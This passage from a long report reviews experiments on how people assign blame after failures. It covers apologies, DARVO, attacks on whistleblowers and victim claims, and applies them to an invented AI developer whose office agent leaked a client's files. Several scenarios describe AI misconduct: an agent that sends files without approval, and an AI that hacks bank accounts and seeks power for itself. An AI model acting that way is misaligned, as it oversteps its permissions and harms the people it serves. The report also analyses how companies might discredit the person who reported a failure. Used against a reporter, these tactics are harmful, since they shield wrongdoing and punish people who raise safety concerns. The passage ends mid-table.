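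Harland and colleagues cite an early study in which an apology made a robot likeable again but did less to restore its perceived intelligence. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), average trust in a robot showed a statistically significant drop, from 70.59 to 64.24 (p = .047), after it declined to help a human teammate without explaining why. The drop was not significant when the robot explained itself (p = .090), but the two results are too close to show that the explanation helped.

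*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people about different kinds of apology from chatbots, and many distinguished between the responsibility of the code, the programmer and the company. An apology from the chatbot does not settle how responsibility is divided among them. If Corvane's agent wrote to the client, "I'm sorry, I sent your files to the wrong person," Corvane itself would not yet have acknowledged anything. Its managers might not know about the message, and their own statement could contradict it.

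### Blaming the users

When a chatbot fails, the company that owns it can say that people misused it. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) tested this reply in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*. They call it "mirroring", a term from Prahl and Goh's earlier study of real AI failures, and treat it as a form of denial because the company shifts the blame to someone else.

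In a first study, 58 US consumers read a newspaper report that offered four possible culprits for a chatbot's failure: the company using it, its developer, the chatbot itself and the customers. Participants did not agree on who was responsible. In the main experiment, 586 people read one of four news stories about a fictional airline's chatbot, each blaming a different one of the four culprits. The airline then blamed its customers, either with or without expressing empathy for them.

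When the airline expressed no empathy, its reputation averaged 3.96 out of seven if the news story had also blamed customers, and 3.46 if it had blamed somebody else. When the airline expressed empathy, the averages were 4.28 and 4.29. Participants also felt more empathy for the airline when it had expressed empathy for its customers. The paper is inconsistent about how it grouped the four stories. In one place it compares the airline with everyone else, and in another it compares customers with everyone else. This report uses the second grouping, which fits the paper's conclusion.

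Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that an empathetic version of mirroring can significantly reduce the damage to a company's reputation. They did not compare it with an apology, so the airline might have done better by accepting the blame. The finding should also worry third parties, because a few kind words made people think better of a company that was blaming its customers, even though those words were no evidence that the customers were at fault.

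### Who gets the blame when an agent acts

Newer experiments deal with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. The second varied how much the AI decided for itself. The table shows average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

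| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The method: the user only asked it to make money | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method: the AI sought power for itself | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose to break the law, but it made no further difference if the AI also chose its own goal. They still blamed an AI less than a person for the same act. A person who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders received an average blame score of 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a person's orders.

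The fourth experiment added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, safety tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants' average blame rating for the developer was about 78 in the first version and 82 in the second, which was not a significant difference. They evidently did not think that the AI's autonomy excused the company that made it. Adding the developer reduced the blame on the user but hardly changed the blame on the AI.

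This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a developer will be blamed more if it studies its systems than if it doesn't. But in the version where the developer ignored its tests, the user had deliberately ordered the hacking, while in the other version the user had made an innocent request. The malicious user may have drawn some blame away from the developer that knew about the danger.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people divide fault when they cannot blame the AI. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data. Each juror divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that had deployed it. Thirty-six percent of jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI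 is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

One juror first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer had taken over the AI's share, it would have had 55%. Instead, the deployer's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%.

In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. That figure includes jurors who scaled up everyone's share in proportion, and a stricter count that accounts for such scaling gives 27%. There was no comparison group of jurors who reconsidered their answers without hearing about the law, so some of the changes may just have been second thoughts.

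Nguyen and colleagues found more leniency towards the company than Carro and Lagnado did, but their jurors had to divide a fixed total of blame among the parties, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately and could blame all of them heavily. Carro and Lagnado also described a developer that had plainly neglected safety.

The jurors' behaviour suggests that phrases such as "the agent decided to send the files" are risky in a developer's public statement. Readers who accept that description may blame the agent, and some of that blame could later fall on the client. Neither study tested such wording or let the company reply. The experiments that did include replies concerned products such as a recruiting tool, an airline's chatbot and faulty cruise control, so they are a weak guide to how people would judge a frontier developer's response to a failure by its autonomous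 agent.

### Dividing responsibility between companies

Real AI products often involve more companies than these stories do. In *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis*, Torkestani and Mansouri (2026) offer a theory of how people divide responsibility among the AI system, its developer, the deployer, the vendor and the user. They base the theory on a review of existing work and report no new experiment.

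They think responsibility is hard to assign because one party may have caused the technical failure, another may control what the customer deals with, and a third may have the duty to govern the system. Corvane built the office agent, so it may be responsible for the fault that sent the files to a stranger. But the client, as deployer, might have chosen which folders the agent could open, a vendor might have promised to monitor it, and an employee of the client might have typed a careless instruction. Blaming "the AI company" for everything would miss these differences, and so would excusing Corvane because others were involved.

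In the theory, the way an incident is set up affects whom people blame. Whom they blame then affects how they judge each party's ability, integrity and fairness, and their own relationship with that party. An incident can become a scandal if the public starts to treat it as a moral matter. Torkestani and Mansouri use the theory to reconcile experiments in which people were lenient towards algorithms with other findings that people hold a firm responsible for its robot or chatbot.

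They recommend a response called "accountable transparency", which has six parts. The examples below are invented.

| Part | What Corvane might tell its client |
|---|---|
| Timely notice | "This morning our agent sent 14 of your files to an outside address." |
| An intelligible account | "It confused two contacts with the same name, and it did not ask anyone before sending." |
| Acknowledgement of its own role | "You chose the folders, but we decided that the agent could send files without approval." |
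| Remedy | "We will pay for the work of containing the leak." |
| Evidence of correction | "Here are the logs of the new version handling the same request." |
| Recourse | "If you dispute our account, an independent reviewer will examine it at our expense." |

This requires more than Hexxa's most caring apology, which promised money and research but gave applicants no evidence that the tool was fixed and no way to challenge a rejection. It also lets a company accept only its own share of the blame. Whether observers would reward that precision is unknown, and some might hear the sentence about the client's folders as an excuse. Torkestani and Mansouri say that the evidence is stronger on immediate reactions, such as blame and trust, than on lasting reputation or market performance.

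## Experiments on attacking the person who reports

None of the experiments on AI failures tested a company's attack on the person who reported the failure. Hexxa was responding to a news report, and the airline blamed its customers as a group. The closest evidence on attacking an accuser comes from two papers about violence between individuals. In both, people who read an accuser's account and a reply that used DARVO (deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender) thought worse of the accuser afterwards. The two papers' results differ on whether DARVO makes the accused more believable.

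### DARVO compared with a confession

Harsey and Freyd (2020) ran two experiments, reported in *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*. In Experiment 1, 316 American students read about a violent incident between two people who were dating. A short introduction stated as fact that one partner had been violent and that the other had visible bruises the next day. The students then read each partner's account. The victim's account was the same in every version, apart from the sexes of the couple. The violent partner responded with DARVO in half of the versions, and in the other half gave much the same account as the victim, took responsibility and expressed remorse.

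| Average rating (0–3) | After DARVO | After a remorseful confession |
|---|---|---|
| Victim: believable | 2.01 | 2.42 |
| Victim: responsible for what happened | 1.52 | 1.19 |
| Victim: abusive | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Accused: believable | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Accused: responsible for what happened | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Accused: abusive | 2.08 | 2.53 |

All six differences were statistically significant. DARVO shifted some of the blame to the victim, even though the introduction had already told the students who had been violent. But it lowered the accused's believability by 0.75 points and the victim's by only 0.41, so the victim's lead grew. Harsey and Freyd had predicted that DARVO would make the accused more believable, and they suggest that its hostility may have alienated readers.

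The main weakness is the comparison with a confession. Students who read the confession had two people telling them the same story, one of whom had every reason to deny it. Without that support, belief in the victim would probably fall whatever the accused said instead. Someone who confesses to violence is also easy to believe. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of attacking the victim from the effect of not apologising, and a polite denial might have damaged the victim's credibility just as much.

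The paper is also unclear about when the students rated the victim. In one place it describes six questions after both accounts, and in another it puts the questions about each person directly after that person's account. If students rated the victim before they reached the reply, it could hardly have changed their ratings unless they read ahead.

The effect also differed by the victim's sex. Male victims' believability was 1.90 after DARVO and 2.49 after a confession. For female victims, it was 2.13 and 2.33, a difference that was not significant. Because the effect depends this much on who the victim is, it may not apply in the same way to an engineer or a researcher.

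### DARVO compared with silence or a half-apology

Harsey and Freyd (2023), in *The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender and Insincere Apologies*, used a different story and comparison. Their 235 participants, again students (the main analysis used about 230 of them), read about Emily, a student who had accused her history professor of groping her in his office. Everybody read Emily's statement. In the DARVO versions, the professor said he had never touched her, claimed that she had flirted with him to get a good grade, and complained that a false accusation might end his career. In the versions without DARVO, he either made no statement or said he was sorry "if" he had made Emily uncomfortable. Some participants read both the DARVO response and this half-apology.

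The table shows what participants thought should happen to each of them.

| Should this person face punishment? | Without DARVO | With DARVO |
|---|---|---|
| Professor: yes | 82.3% | 60.7% |
| Professor: not sure | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| Professor: no | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| Emily: yes | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| Emily: not sure | 6.3% | 23.1% |
| Emily: no | 92.9% | 66.9% |

Roughly two thirds of the shift on each question went to "not sure". Some of that doubt is reasonable, because a reader who has heard only one side should become less certain when the other side flatly denies it. The tenth of participants who wanted to punish Emily are harder to defend, since they had only the professor's word against her. Doubt may be enough to protect an accused party if the people deciding on a punishment won't act unless they are sure.

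The effects on the ratings were modest. *The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender and Insincere Apologies* reports that DARVO explained about 9% of the variation in how abusive participants thought each person had been, and 8% of the variation in Emily's believability (both partial η²). The figures for the professor's responsibility and believability were 2% and 3%. Participants who read the half-apology rated the professor as slightly less abusive (2.26 versus 2.49), but it made no reliable difference to the other ratings or to punishment.

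This time DARVO made the accused more believable, the opposite of the 2020 result. Harsey and Freyd suggest that DARVO may work better for sexual violence than for domestic violence. The change in what DARVO was compared with seems a simpler explanation to test first. A man who uses DARVO may well be less believable than one who confesses, but more believable than one who stays silent or apologises "if" something happened.

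The 2023 experiment has a similar weakness. The professor who attacked Emily also flatly denied touching her, while the silent and apologetic professors did not, so his denial may explain most of the difference in results. Neither paper includes an accused person who denies the charge without attacking anyone. If Corvane had already decided to deny that its agent leaked any files, it couldn't use these experiments to decide whether to call the former engineer a liar as well.

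### Teaching people to recognise DARVO

Experiment 2 in the 2020 paper tested whether explaining DARVO to people reduces its effect on their judgments. All 360 students read a woman's account of a sexual assault at a party and the accused man's reply. He denied it, said she had drunk too much and invented the story to protect her reputation, and complained about the damage to his own. Before judging the two, 241 of the students also read a paragraph that explained what DARVO stands for and how people may use it to deflect blame.

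Of the students who read the explanation, 58% thought the man should be punished, compared with 43.7% of those who didn't read it. For the woman, the figures were 5.4% and 12.6%. The explanation also lowered the man's believability from 2.64 to 2.29 and raised the woman's from 3.30 to 3.49. (The paper gives the scale as 0 to 3, but an average of 3.49 means it must have run from 1 to 4.) The explanation had no significant effect on how responsible students held either of them.

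These are large changes for one paragraph of teaching. But the students read that paragraph alongside a statement the researchers had written to match it, so many of them could probably guess the conclusion the researchers expected.

A more serious problem is that the accused man was always guilty. A falsely accused person will also deny the accusation, say that the accuser is wrong, and complain of a damaged reputation. Harsey and Freyd say that research had not yet established whether guilty people use DARVO more than innocent people do. If innocent people use it about as often, the lesson makes people harsher towards everyone who is accused without making them better at telling who did it. A fair test would include some innocent people and count how often readers told them apart from the guilty.

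Readers can also apply the label to the wrong person. After the explanation, 73.9% of students said that the man had used DARVO. But 14.9% said that the woman had used it, and another 21.2% were not sure about her, although she had only described the assault. A developer that knew the term could easily accuse a dismissed engineer of DARVO, and these figures suggest that a minority of readers would believe the accusation.

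### Colleagues and the whistleblower

An attack on a reporter will do more damage if people already dislike reporters. Curtis, Robertson and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Ostracism as a Sanction Against Wrongdoers and Whistleblowers*, found some evidence that they do. Participants in two experiments imagined working in sales at a car parts company. One colleague, Joe, took his spouse to a convention and claimed the spouse's costs from the company. Another, Phil, found out and told the sales manager. Participants then rated how likely they were to shun each man, for example by ignoring his greetings, refusing to sit with him at meals or leaving him out when they went for coffee.

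In both experiments, participants were more willing to ostracise Phil, who had reported the false claim, than Joe, who had made it. Curtis and colleagues think that people first make a quick moral judgement of what each man did, that this judgement affects how much they like him, and that their liking then determines whether they would ostracise him. In the second experiment, participants judged the act of reporting differently depending on whether the company required staff to report suspicious expenses or had no policy on it.

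Joe's offence was small, however. Many people would think it petty to report a colleague for a spouse's restaurant bills, and nothing suggests that anyone outside the company could be harmed. Corvane's engineer was warning about other people's confidential files. Colleagues might respect that more, but they might also resent it more if the company lost a contract over the story and their jobs were at risk.

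Kennedy and Schweitzer (2018), in *Building trust by tearing others down*, found a much more encouraging result for accusers. In one experiment, 592 people read about a glue manufacturer whose product contained a chemical that might cause kidney cancer in young children. One presenter proposed selling the glue in developing countries with weaker rules, among other dubious ideas. Participants' trust in another presenter averaged 5.65 out of seven if that presenter called these proposals unethical and 5.26 if the presenter stayed silent. It averaged 5.35 if the presenter only remarked, before anyone had proposed it, that selling the glue in such countries would be wrong.

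Kennedy and Schweitzer then ran an experiment with real cheating. Students solved number puzzles in groups of four, two of whom were actors, and everyone in the group earned ten cents for each puzzle that any member solved. One actor overstated everybody's score to the experimenter. In half of the sessions, the other actor called this "pretty unethical". The students could then send up to $3 of their pay to the two actors, knowing that the experimenter would double it and that the actors could return any amount. They sent the accuser an average of $1.51, compared with $1.19 when he had kept quiet. They trusted the accuser more even though they had all profited from the cheating and none of them had objected to it.

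That analysis covers 99 students and leaves out 19 who suspected that the researchers had staged the scene. With those students included, the difference in money fell just short of significance (p = .055), but the accuser's gain in rated trust remained significant.

Trust in accusers depended strongly on whether the accusation was true. In a further experiment, participants first heard the accusation and later saw the evidence. Accusers who turned out to be right scored 4.78 for trust, compared with 4.39 for people who had said nothing. When the accusation turned out to be wrong, accusers scored 3.58 and people who had said nothing scored 4.11. Relative to staying silent, being wrong lowered trust slightly more than being right raised it. This gives potential reporters who are unsure of the facts some reason to keep quiet, which is a problem for safety reporting because early warnings are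 often uncertain.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Curtis and colleagues. Kennedy and Schweitzer asked whether people would rely on an accuser's work and promises, and people can trust a colleague's honesty without wanting to have lunch with them. Kennedy and Schweitzer also compared accusers with people who had stayed silent, while Curtis and colleagues compared the whistleblower with the wrongdoer. The accuser in Kennedy and Schweitzer's study spoke up in front of the person he was accusing, whereas Phil went to the boss.

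In Vanderbilt University's *How making an accusation makes you seem more trustworthy*, Kennedy cautions that trust may work differently in whistleblowing, which reveals extraordinary misconduct to people outside the organisation, or when the accuser is the one who was wronged. An engineer who goes to a newspaper fits the first case, and one who also complains of unfair dismissal fits both.

### Attacks on motives, record and competence

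Kennedy and Schweitzer's explanation for the gain in trust also suggests how a company could take it away. They argue that observers trust an accuser more if they think he is defending a moral rule, but not if they suspect a selfish motive. To create that suspicion, they tested an accuser who had just recommended looking for loopholes in an environmental law. When he called someone else's proposal unethical, he looked like a hypocrite, and the accusation neither raised nor lowered trust in him. A company that digs up an old lapse by its accuser may therefore cancel the gain in trust without turning people against the accuser.

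A company usually wants to discredit the allegation as well as the person. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) measured how much an attack on a scientist reduces support for the scientist's findings. The scientist's position is closer to that of an outside researcher who publishes an incident report about an AI system. In the first experiment, 439 students judged unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims stood alone, and others came with one sentence of criticism. The table shows how far each criticism shifted attitudes to the claim on a six-point scale.

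| Criticism | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | −0.79 |
| The scientist fabricated data for this claim | −0.70 |
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | −0.59 |
| Other researchers think the scientist is sloppy | −0.15 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 |

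The four largest shifts did not reliably differ from one another, and the two smallest did not reliably differ from zero. An attack on the scientist's motives or past honesty did about as much damage as an attack on the evidence, while an attack on the scientist's ability did very little damage. In a second experiment, with 199 adults, Barnes and colleagues reached the same general conclusion about personal attacks.

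Barnes and colleagues accept that personal attacks are not always fallacies. Doubting a scientist with a record of fraud, for example, is sensible if you can't check the data yourself. But it is odd that people treated a consulting fee as about as damaging as a missing control group, because a missing control group is a known defect in a study and a fee only makes a defect more likely.

In the invented statements above, Corvane called its accuser "a poor engineer with a grudge". On this evidence, the alleged grudge would damage the accuser's credibility most, because it suggests a motive for lying. The remark about the accuser's ability would have little effect. A researcher who had worked for one of Corvane's competitors would be even easier to discredit.

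A company's own attack would probably have less effect than these figures suggest, for two reasons. The questionnaire presented every criticism as a fact, with no hint that its source had an interest in the matter. The allegations of fraud were also backed by an official ethics committee, which may be why they had more effect than a vague report that colleagues found someone sloppy. Corvane has neither advantage, so it would need documents or a journalist willing to repeat the claim as news.

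A reporter can avoid personal attacks by staying anonymous, but may then be less credible. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) describes an experiment in which investigators read simulated online exchanges with a whistleblower and found anonymous whistleblowers less credible than those who gave their names. Supporting evidence seems a better defence. *Reject or Protect*, a paper on reports of abuse at work, argues that people find women less credible than men when nothing else backs up their report, and that corroboration removes this doubt. If the same is true of safety reports, a second witness or a copy of the logs would protect Corvane's engineer better than a spotless reputation.

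### The character of the person harmed

A company can also gain from unflattering facts about the person it harmed, who is often not the person who reported the harm. In one field experiment and three online experiments, Reich, Campbell and Madrigal (2020), in *Who Deserves Faulty Products*, studied how consumers react when a customer who suffers from a faulty product or service has behaved immorally in some unrelated way. People blamed an immoral victim more and were less willing to act against the company, for example by signing a petition or criticising it to others. In one test involving United Airlines, 84% of participants who knew nothing of the victim's past wrongdoing signed a petition against the airline, compared with 65% of those who knew about it.

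Reich and colleagues think that people see an immoral victim as someone who deserves to suffer in general, and so feel less need to punish whoever caused the suffering. The victim's morality had an effect, but other traits, such as sociability, did not. The effect may weaken when the harm is severe, and it depends on what people believe about justice.

This is a worse error than doubting a scientist with a financial interest. A scientist's motives are relevant to whether the claim is true, but a customer's past has no bearing on why the product failed. Suppose the files Corvane's agent leaked showed that the client had been cheating its suppliers. The leak would be just as much Corvane's fault, but perhaps few people would want to hold it to account. Corvane wouldn't have to attack anyone, because the newspapers would report the cheating anyway.

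*Who is injured determines who gets the blame* (2010) summarises research at the University of Missouri, which found that consumers blame an organisation more for a crisis that injures customers than for one that injures its own employees or members. Who was injured mattered more to them than how serious the crisis was. The research covered injuries, not dismissals, but if the pattern extends to retaliation, the public may care less about what Corvane does to its engineer than about what it did to its client, and firing the engineer would damage Corvane's reputation less than the engineer might hope.

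### Companies that attack their accusers

At least one experiment has tested counter-attacks by organisations. In *I Didn't Do It* (Page, 2019), 617 participants judged a business or a government body that had been falsely accused of harming people. Page compared four kinds of *kategoria* (accusing the accuser) with other forms of denial. The kind of denial significantly affected the outcome, and participants were more favourable to the government body than to the business.

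Everyone in Page's experiment judged an innocent organisation, so it complements Harsey and Freyd's work, in which the accused were always guilty or at least presented as guilty. Page's experiment can't show how a counter-attack works for a company that did what its accuser said, or whether people could tell that company from an innocent one.

A study of government organisations, reported in the Institute for Public Relations' *In government organizations refuting rumors with facts is typically more effective*, suggests that answering an accusation with facts usually works better than expressing anger at it and calling it unfair. For people the crisis did not affect, the angry reply may have worked about as well as the factual one. Most people who read about an AI incident are unaffected by it, so a developer might lose little with the general public by sounding indignant, though its clients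 would presumably want the facts.

A company can also undermine its accuser without saying anything hostile. In the pet-food experiment described earlier, an employee's public support for the company made readers think less of the accuser's message. According to the Institute for Public Relations, it also made them hold the company less responsible for the contamination. Such support may help a company more than an open attack, because a loyal employee seems less like a bully than a press office does.

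Some of DARVO's effects in assault cases probably carry over to companies. Barnes and colleagues found that questioning someone's motives reduces support for their claims even when the claims are about foot powder, so the effect doesn't depend on beliefs about sexual violence. Questioning a safety engineer's motives would probably have the same effect, particularly because most readers already know the "disgruntled former employee" explanation.

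Other parts are much less certain. Unlike many assaults, a software failure leaves logs, though an attack on the engineer may persuade people not to ask for them. When a professor says that a false accusation could end his career, readers can easily imagine it. They may feel less sympathy for a company that says an accusation could ruin it, and experiments on victim claims made without an attack test that more directly. Harsey and Freyd's participants were mostly young women at university, and women in both papers were more inclined than men to believe the victim. Investors or engineers might react quite differently.

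A simple experiment would settle most of this. Readers would see a report that Corvane's agent had leaked a client's files, followed by a refusal to comment, a factual denial, or the same denial with an attack on the motives of the engineer who reported the leak. They would then see logs that confirm the leak in half of the versions and clear the company in the rest. Comparing the two denials would show what the attack adds, and readers' ratings before they saw the logs would show whether the attack makes them any worse at spotting a guilty company.

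## Experiments on accused parties who claim to be the victim

An accused party can also claim to be a victim without openly attacking anyone. Gray and Wegner (2011), in *To Escape Blame, Don't Be a Hero – Be a Victim*, give some reason to expect this to reduce blame. They found that people assigned less blame to wrongdoers who had suffered in the past, but that past good deeds did not lower blame.

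An idea from *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) explains this result, which is surprising if you think people weigh each other's good deeds against their bad ones. The paper distinguishes moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, from moral patiency, the capacity to have right or wrong done to you. Across seven studies, the more people saw someone as an agent, the less they saw that person as a patient, and vice versa. They thought that people who do good or evil were less vulnerable to harm, and that people who receive good or evil were less capable of doing either. Heroes and villains are both agents, so a record of good deeds only confirms that someone can act and should answer for it, whereas a record of suffering makes the same person look like a patient.

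If this account is right, a developer accused of a safety failure would gain little from pointing to its past safety research and more from describing the harm it has suffered. That is a poor way to assign blame, because a company's past suffering seldom has any bearing on whether it could have prevented the failure.

*Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* (2012) argues that the theory defines morality too narrowly, as always involving an agent and a patient, and raises concerns about the data. Sympathy might explain the lower blame just as well as typecasting does, but it doesn't seem to be the full explanation. In an experiment with 803 people, *Virtuous victims* (Jordan and Kouchaki, 2021) found that participants rated victims of wrongdoing as more moral and trustworthy than people to whom nothing had happened. They did not rate accident victims more highly, although those victims had suffered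 too. The finding is also hard to reconcile with typecasting, which says that people see victims as less capable of good.

### The word "victim" in a news report

The most thorough tests of victim claims come from Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026), in *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*. They ran five experiments with 2,941 American participants and preregistered them, meaning that they recorded their methods and main analyses in advance. Participants read a short invented news report about an accusation. In the first experiment, a student called Emma accused another student, David, of sexually assaulting her at a party. The headline and a quotation came in different versions:

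- Accuser as victim: Emma was a victim of sexual assault.
- Accused as victim: David was a victim of false allegations.
- Baseline: the report did not call anyone a victim.

David firmly denied the accusation in every version, so only the victim label changed, unlike in Harsey and Freyd's experiments on DARVO. The label still somewhat attacks Emma, because calling David a victim of false allegations implies that she made them.

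Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much empathy they had for each student, how believable each was, how much harm each had experienced and how responsible each was for the incident. Flusberg and colleagues reversed the responsibility ratings and averaged the four answers into a support score. A student could therefore get a higher score without being blamed less. The quotation that called David a victim also said that the experience had traumatised him, so participants who rated his harm higher may just have been repeating what they had read.

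The table shows average support for the accused party in all five experiments.

| Accused party | Accuser as victim | Baseline | Accused as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man whom a woman accuses of sexual assault | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.77 |
| A woman whom a man accuses of sexual assault | 2.54 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| A student whom another of the same sex accuses of sexual assault | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.68 |
| A film star or a plumber whom an ex-girlfriend accuses of physical assault | 2.23 | 2.67 | 2.87 |
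| A police officer who shot an unarmed man | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.12 |

The usual measure of such differences is Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Support for David was reliably higher when the report called him the victim than when it called Emma the victim (*d* = 0.42), and higher than in the baseline (*d* = 0.30).

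The first experiment was the only one in which calling the accused a victim reliably helped them compared with the baseline. In the others, most of the effect came from the difference between a report that took the accused's side and one that took the accuser's. The baseline is the more useful comparison for a company deciding whether to claim to be a victim, because its alternative is to leave the claim out. In the second and fourth experiments, the accused lost more when the report called the accuser a victim than they gained when it called them one. Corvane's engineer might therefore achieve more by getting the client recognised as a victim than Corvane could by claiming to be one.

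The label may also harm the accuser. In the first experiment, participants rated both students' manipulativeness, callousness and narcissism on a five-point scale. Emma's average rose from 2.31 in the baseline to 2.57 when the report called David the victim (*d* = 0.27), although nobody in the story had said anything about her character.

### Calling yourself a victim

In their first experiment, Flusberg and colleagues tested whether people discount a victim claim when it comes from the accused. David described himself as a victim in some versions, and a friend described him as one in others. David gained 0.58 points over the baseline when he spoke for himself and 0.26 when the friend spoke for him, a difference that could be due to chance.

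They connect this with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless they have a specific reason to suspect them. Readers knew little about David, but people who follow AI companies may well have a reason to suspect those companies.

### Who responds to the label

After giving their ratings, participants saw the report again and copied out the part that had influenced them most. Between 30% and 44% of those who had read a victim label included victim-related wording in their answer. Flusberg and colleagues call them "citers". Citers supported the accused more when the label was on the accused than when it was on the accuser, with *d* ranging from 0.54 to 1.28 across the experiments. Among everyone else, *d* ranged from 0.03 to 0.28, and the difference was significant only in the first experiment.

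Flusberg and colleagues attribute this to how people interpret language. When a writer calls someone a victim, some readers assume the writer has a reason for it and conclude that the person deserves support. Others miss the hint, distrust it or give more weight to the facts.

The comparison between citers may be biased, however, because researchers randomly assigned the reports but participants chose what to cite. Somebody who already believed David would naturally copy out the line that defended him, and somebody who believed Emma would copy out hers. Citers of the two versions would then disagree about David even if the word "victim" had persuaded nobody. The results nearly always held up after Flusberg and colleagues controlled for attitudes such as political views, which partly addresses this concern, but they accept that citing is a crude, after-the-fact measure. The comparisons between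 whole groups in the table don't have this problem, and they show smaller effects.

The largest effects among citers came from the story about the film star and the plumber. Flusberg and colleagues suggest that the label influenced people more there because the story gave few facts about the alleged assault. If so, the label could be a particular problem in AI incidents, since outsiders usually know little about them at first. But in the second experiment, they gave some participants a detailed account of the alleged assault and others a bare one, and the amount of detail made no reliable difference.

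Of the five stories, the police shooting is most like an AI failure that the developer has admitted. Everyone agreed that the officer had fired, and the only open question was how to judge his conduct. When the officer's wife and a witness called him the victim, readers' support for him was only 0.12 points lower than for the man he had shot, compared with a gap of 0.76 points in the baseline. So a victim label can shift opinion even when nobody disputes the event.

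### When the accused is already famous

A victim claim can also backfire. *Who's the "Real" Victim?* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports four experiments. The last used a real case, Christine Blasey Ford's 2018 accusation that Brett Kavanaugh, then a US Supreme Court nominee, had sexually assaulted her. Flusberg and colleagues recount that participants who did not cite the victim wording tended to support Kavanaugh less when the report called him a victim of false allegations. These participants were more liberal than most of the others and less inclined to believe rape myths. They may have noticed the label, rejected it and resented it.

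A well-known AI developer is more like Kavanaugh than David, because many people have already decided whether they trust it. Claiming to be the victim could reassure its supporters but annoy its critics.

*Claims of Victimhood Shield Politicians from Political Scandals* (Kubin and von Sikorski, 2026) reports more favourable results for accused parties who claim to be the victim. In four studies with 3,013 people in the United States, politicians responded to a scandal by stressing how they or their political side had been victimised. Participants saw these politicians as more moral and less responsible for the scandal, and felt sympathy for them. The claims worked on people across the ideological spectrum, so they don't necessarily provoke a backlash from opponents.

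Victim claims could win politicians sympathy without lowering ratings of their competence, and often raised those ratings. This is another small problem for typecasting, which predicts that people see victims as less able to act, though competence and moral agency are not the same thing.

Denial still helped the politicians more than claiming to be a victim did. An earlier version of *Claims of Victimhood Shield Politicians from Political Scandals*, based on three studies, reports that politicians who claimed victimhood got more sympathy than those who apologised. An accused party that cares only about its image would therefore seem to do best by denying everything and next best by claiming to be a victim. But as with Kim and colleagues' tax accountant, a denial is safe only if the evidence against it stays hidden. A claim of victimhood is harder to disprove, because the press can treat even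 a guilty politician unfairly. This may make it attractive to someone who expects the facts to come out.

### Sympathy for companies

Most people doubt that companies can suffer as politicians can. In four experiments, *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014) found that participants thought companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. Participants got angry at companies that were villains but felt no sympathy for companies that were victims. In Gray and Wegner's terms, people see a company as an agent but hardly as a patient, so a company is poorly placed to claim to be the victim.

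In *Strategic consequences of being unsympathetic*, Rai and Diermeier (2018) concluded that for-profit companies in a crisis benefit more than individuals do from focusing on responsibility, because companies attract anger and admiration more easily than sympathy. Corvane would do better to talk about what it will fix than about how hard the week has been for it.

Participants in *Corporations are Cyborgs* attributed more feeling to Google when the researchers gave it human characteristics, and participants who had been senior executives attributed more feeling to companies in general. A developer that claims to be the victim may therefore get more sympathy from its board and some of its investors, who have run companies themselves, than from the public. A familiar chief executive could also help, since *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology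 effectiveness* links the presence of a chief executive to more effective apologies.

Lawyers have also argued about whether companies can have feelings. *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too* describes an AT&T representative telling a court in 2012 that the company had privacy rights because it could be embarrassed. A court in the Philippines refused to let corporations claim moral damages because they have no feelings.

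### Apologies after a cyberattack

Companies can sometimes claim victimhood successfully. *Responding to Cyberattacks* (Antonetti and Baghi, 2024) reports five experiments on organisations that had lost other people's data to criminals. An apology in which the organisation said it was also a victim did better than apologies in which it accepted or rejected responsibility.

In four of the experiments, participants judged invented attacks, and in the fifth, executives considered a possible attack on their own organisation. Antonetti told Muncaster (2024), in *Shifting the Blame*, that the responses differed only slightly in wording. This makes the result easier to attribute to the victim claim than in the experiments where Hexxa's apology came with $2 million. Using executives in the fifth experiment is a mild concern because they seem unusually willing to attribute feelings to companies.

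Antonetti and Baghi's result suggests that a company in a victim crisis should apologise, help the people affected and say that criminals harmed it too, rather than use the denial that Coombs recommends. In *Communication after a cyber-attack*, Antonetti and Baghi explain that accepting responsibility for an outsider's crime makes audiences suspicious and may make the organisation look negligent. They also warn against whining, and say the company should mention its own losses as extra information and keep the focus on its customers.

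Antonetti and Baghi found two conditions without which the claim did not work, and two more that strengthened it.

| Condition | Role | What Corvane would need |
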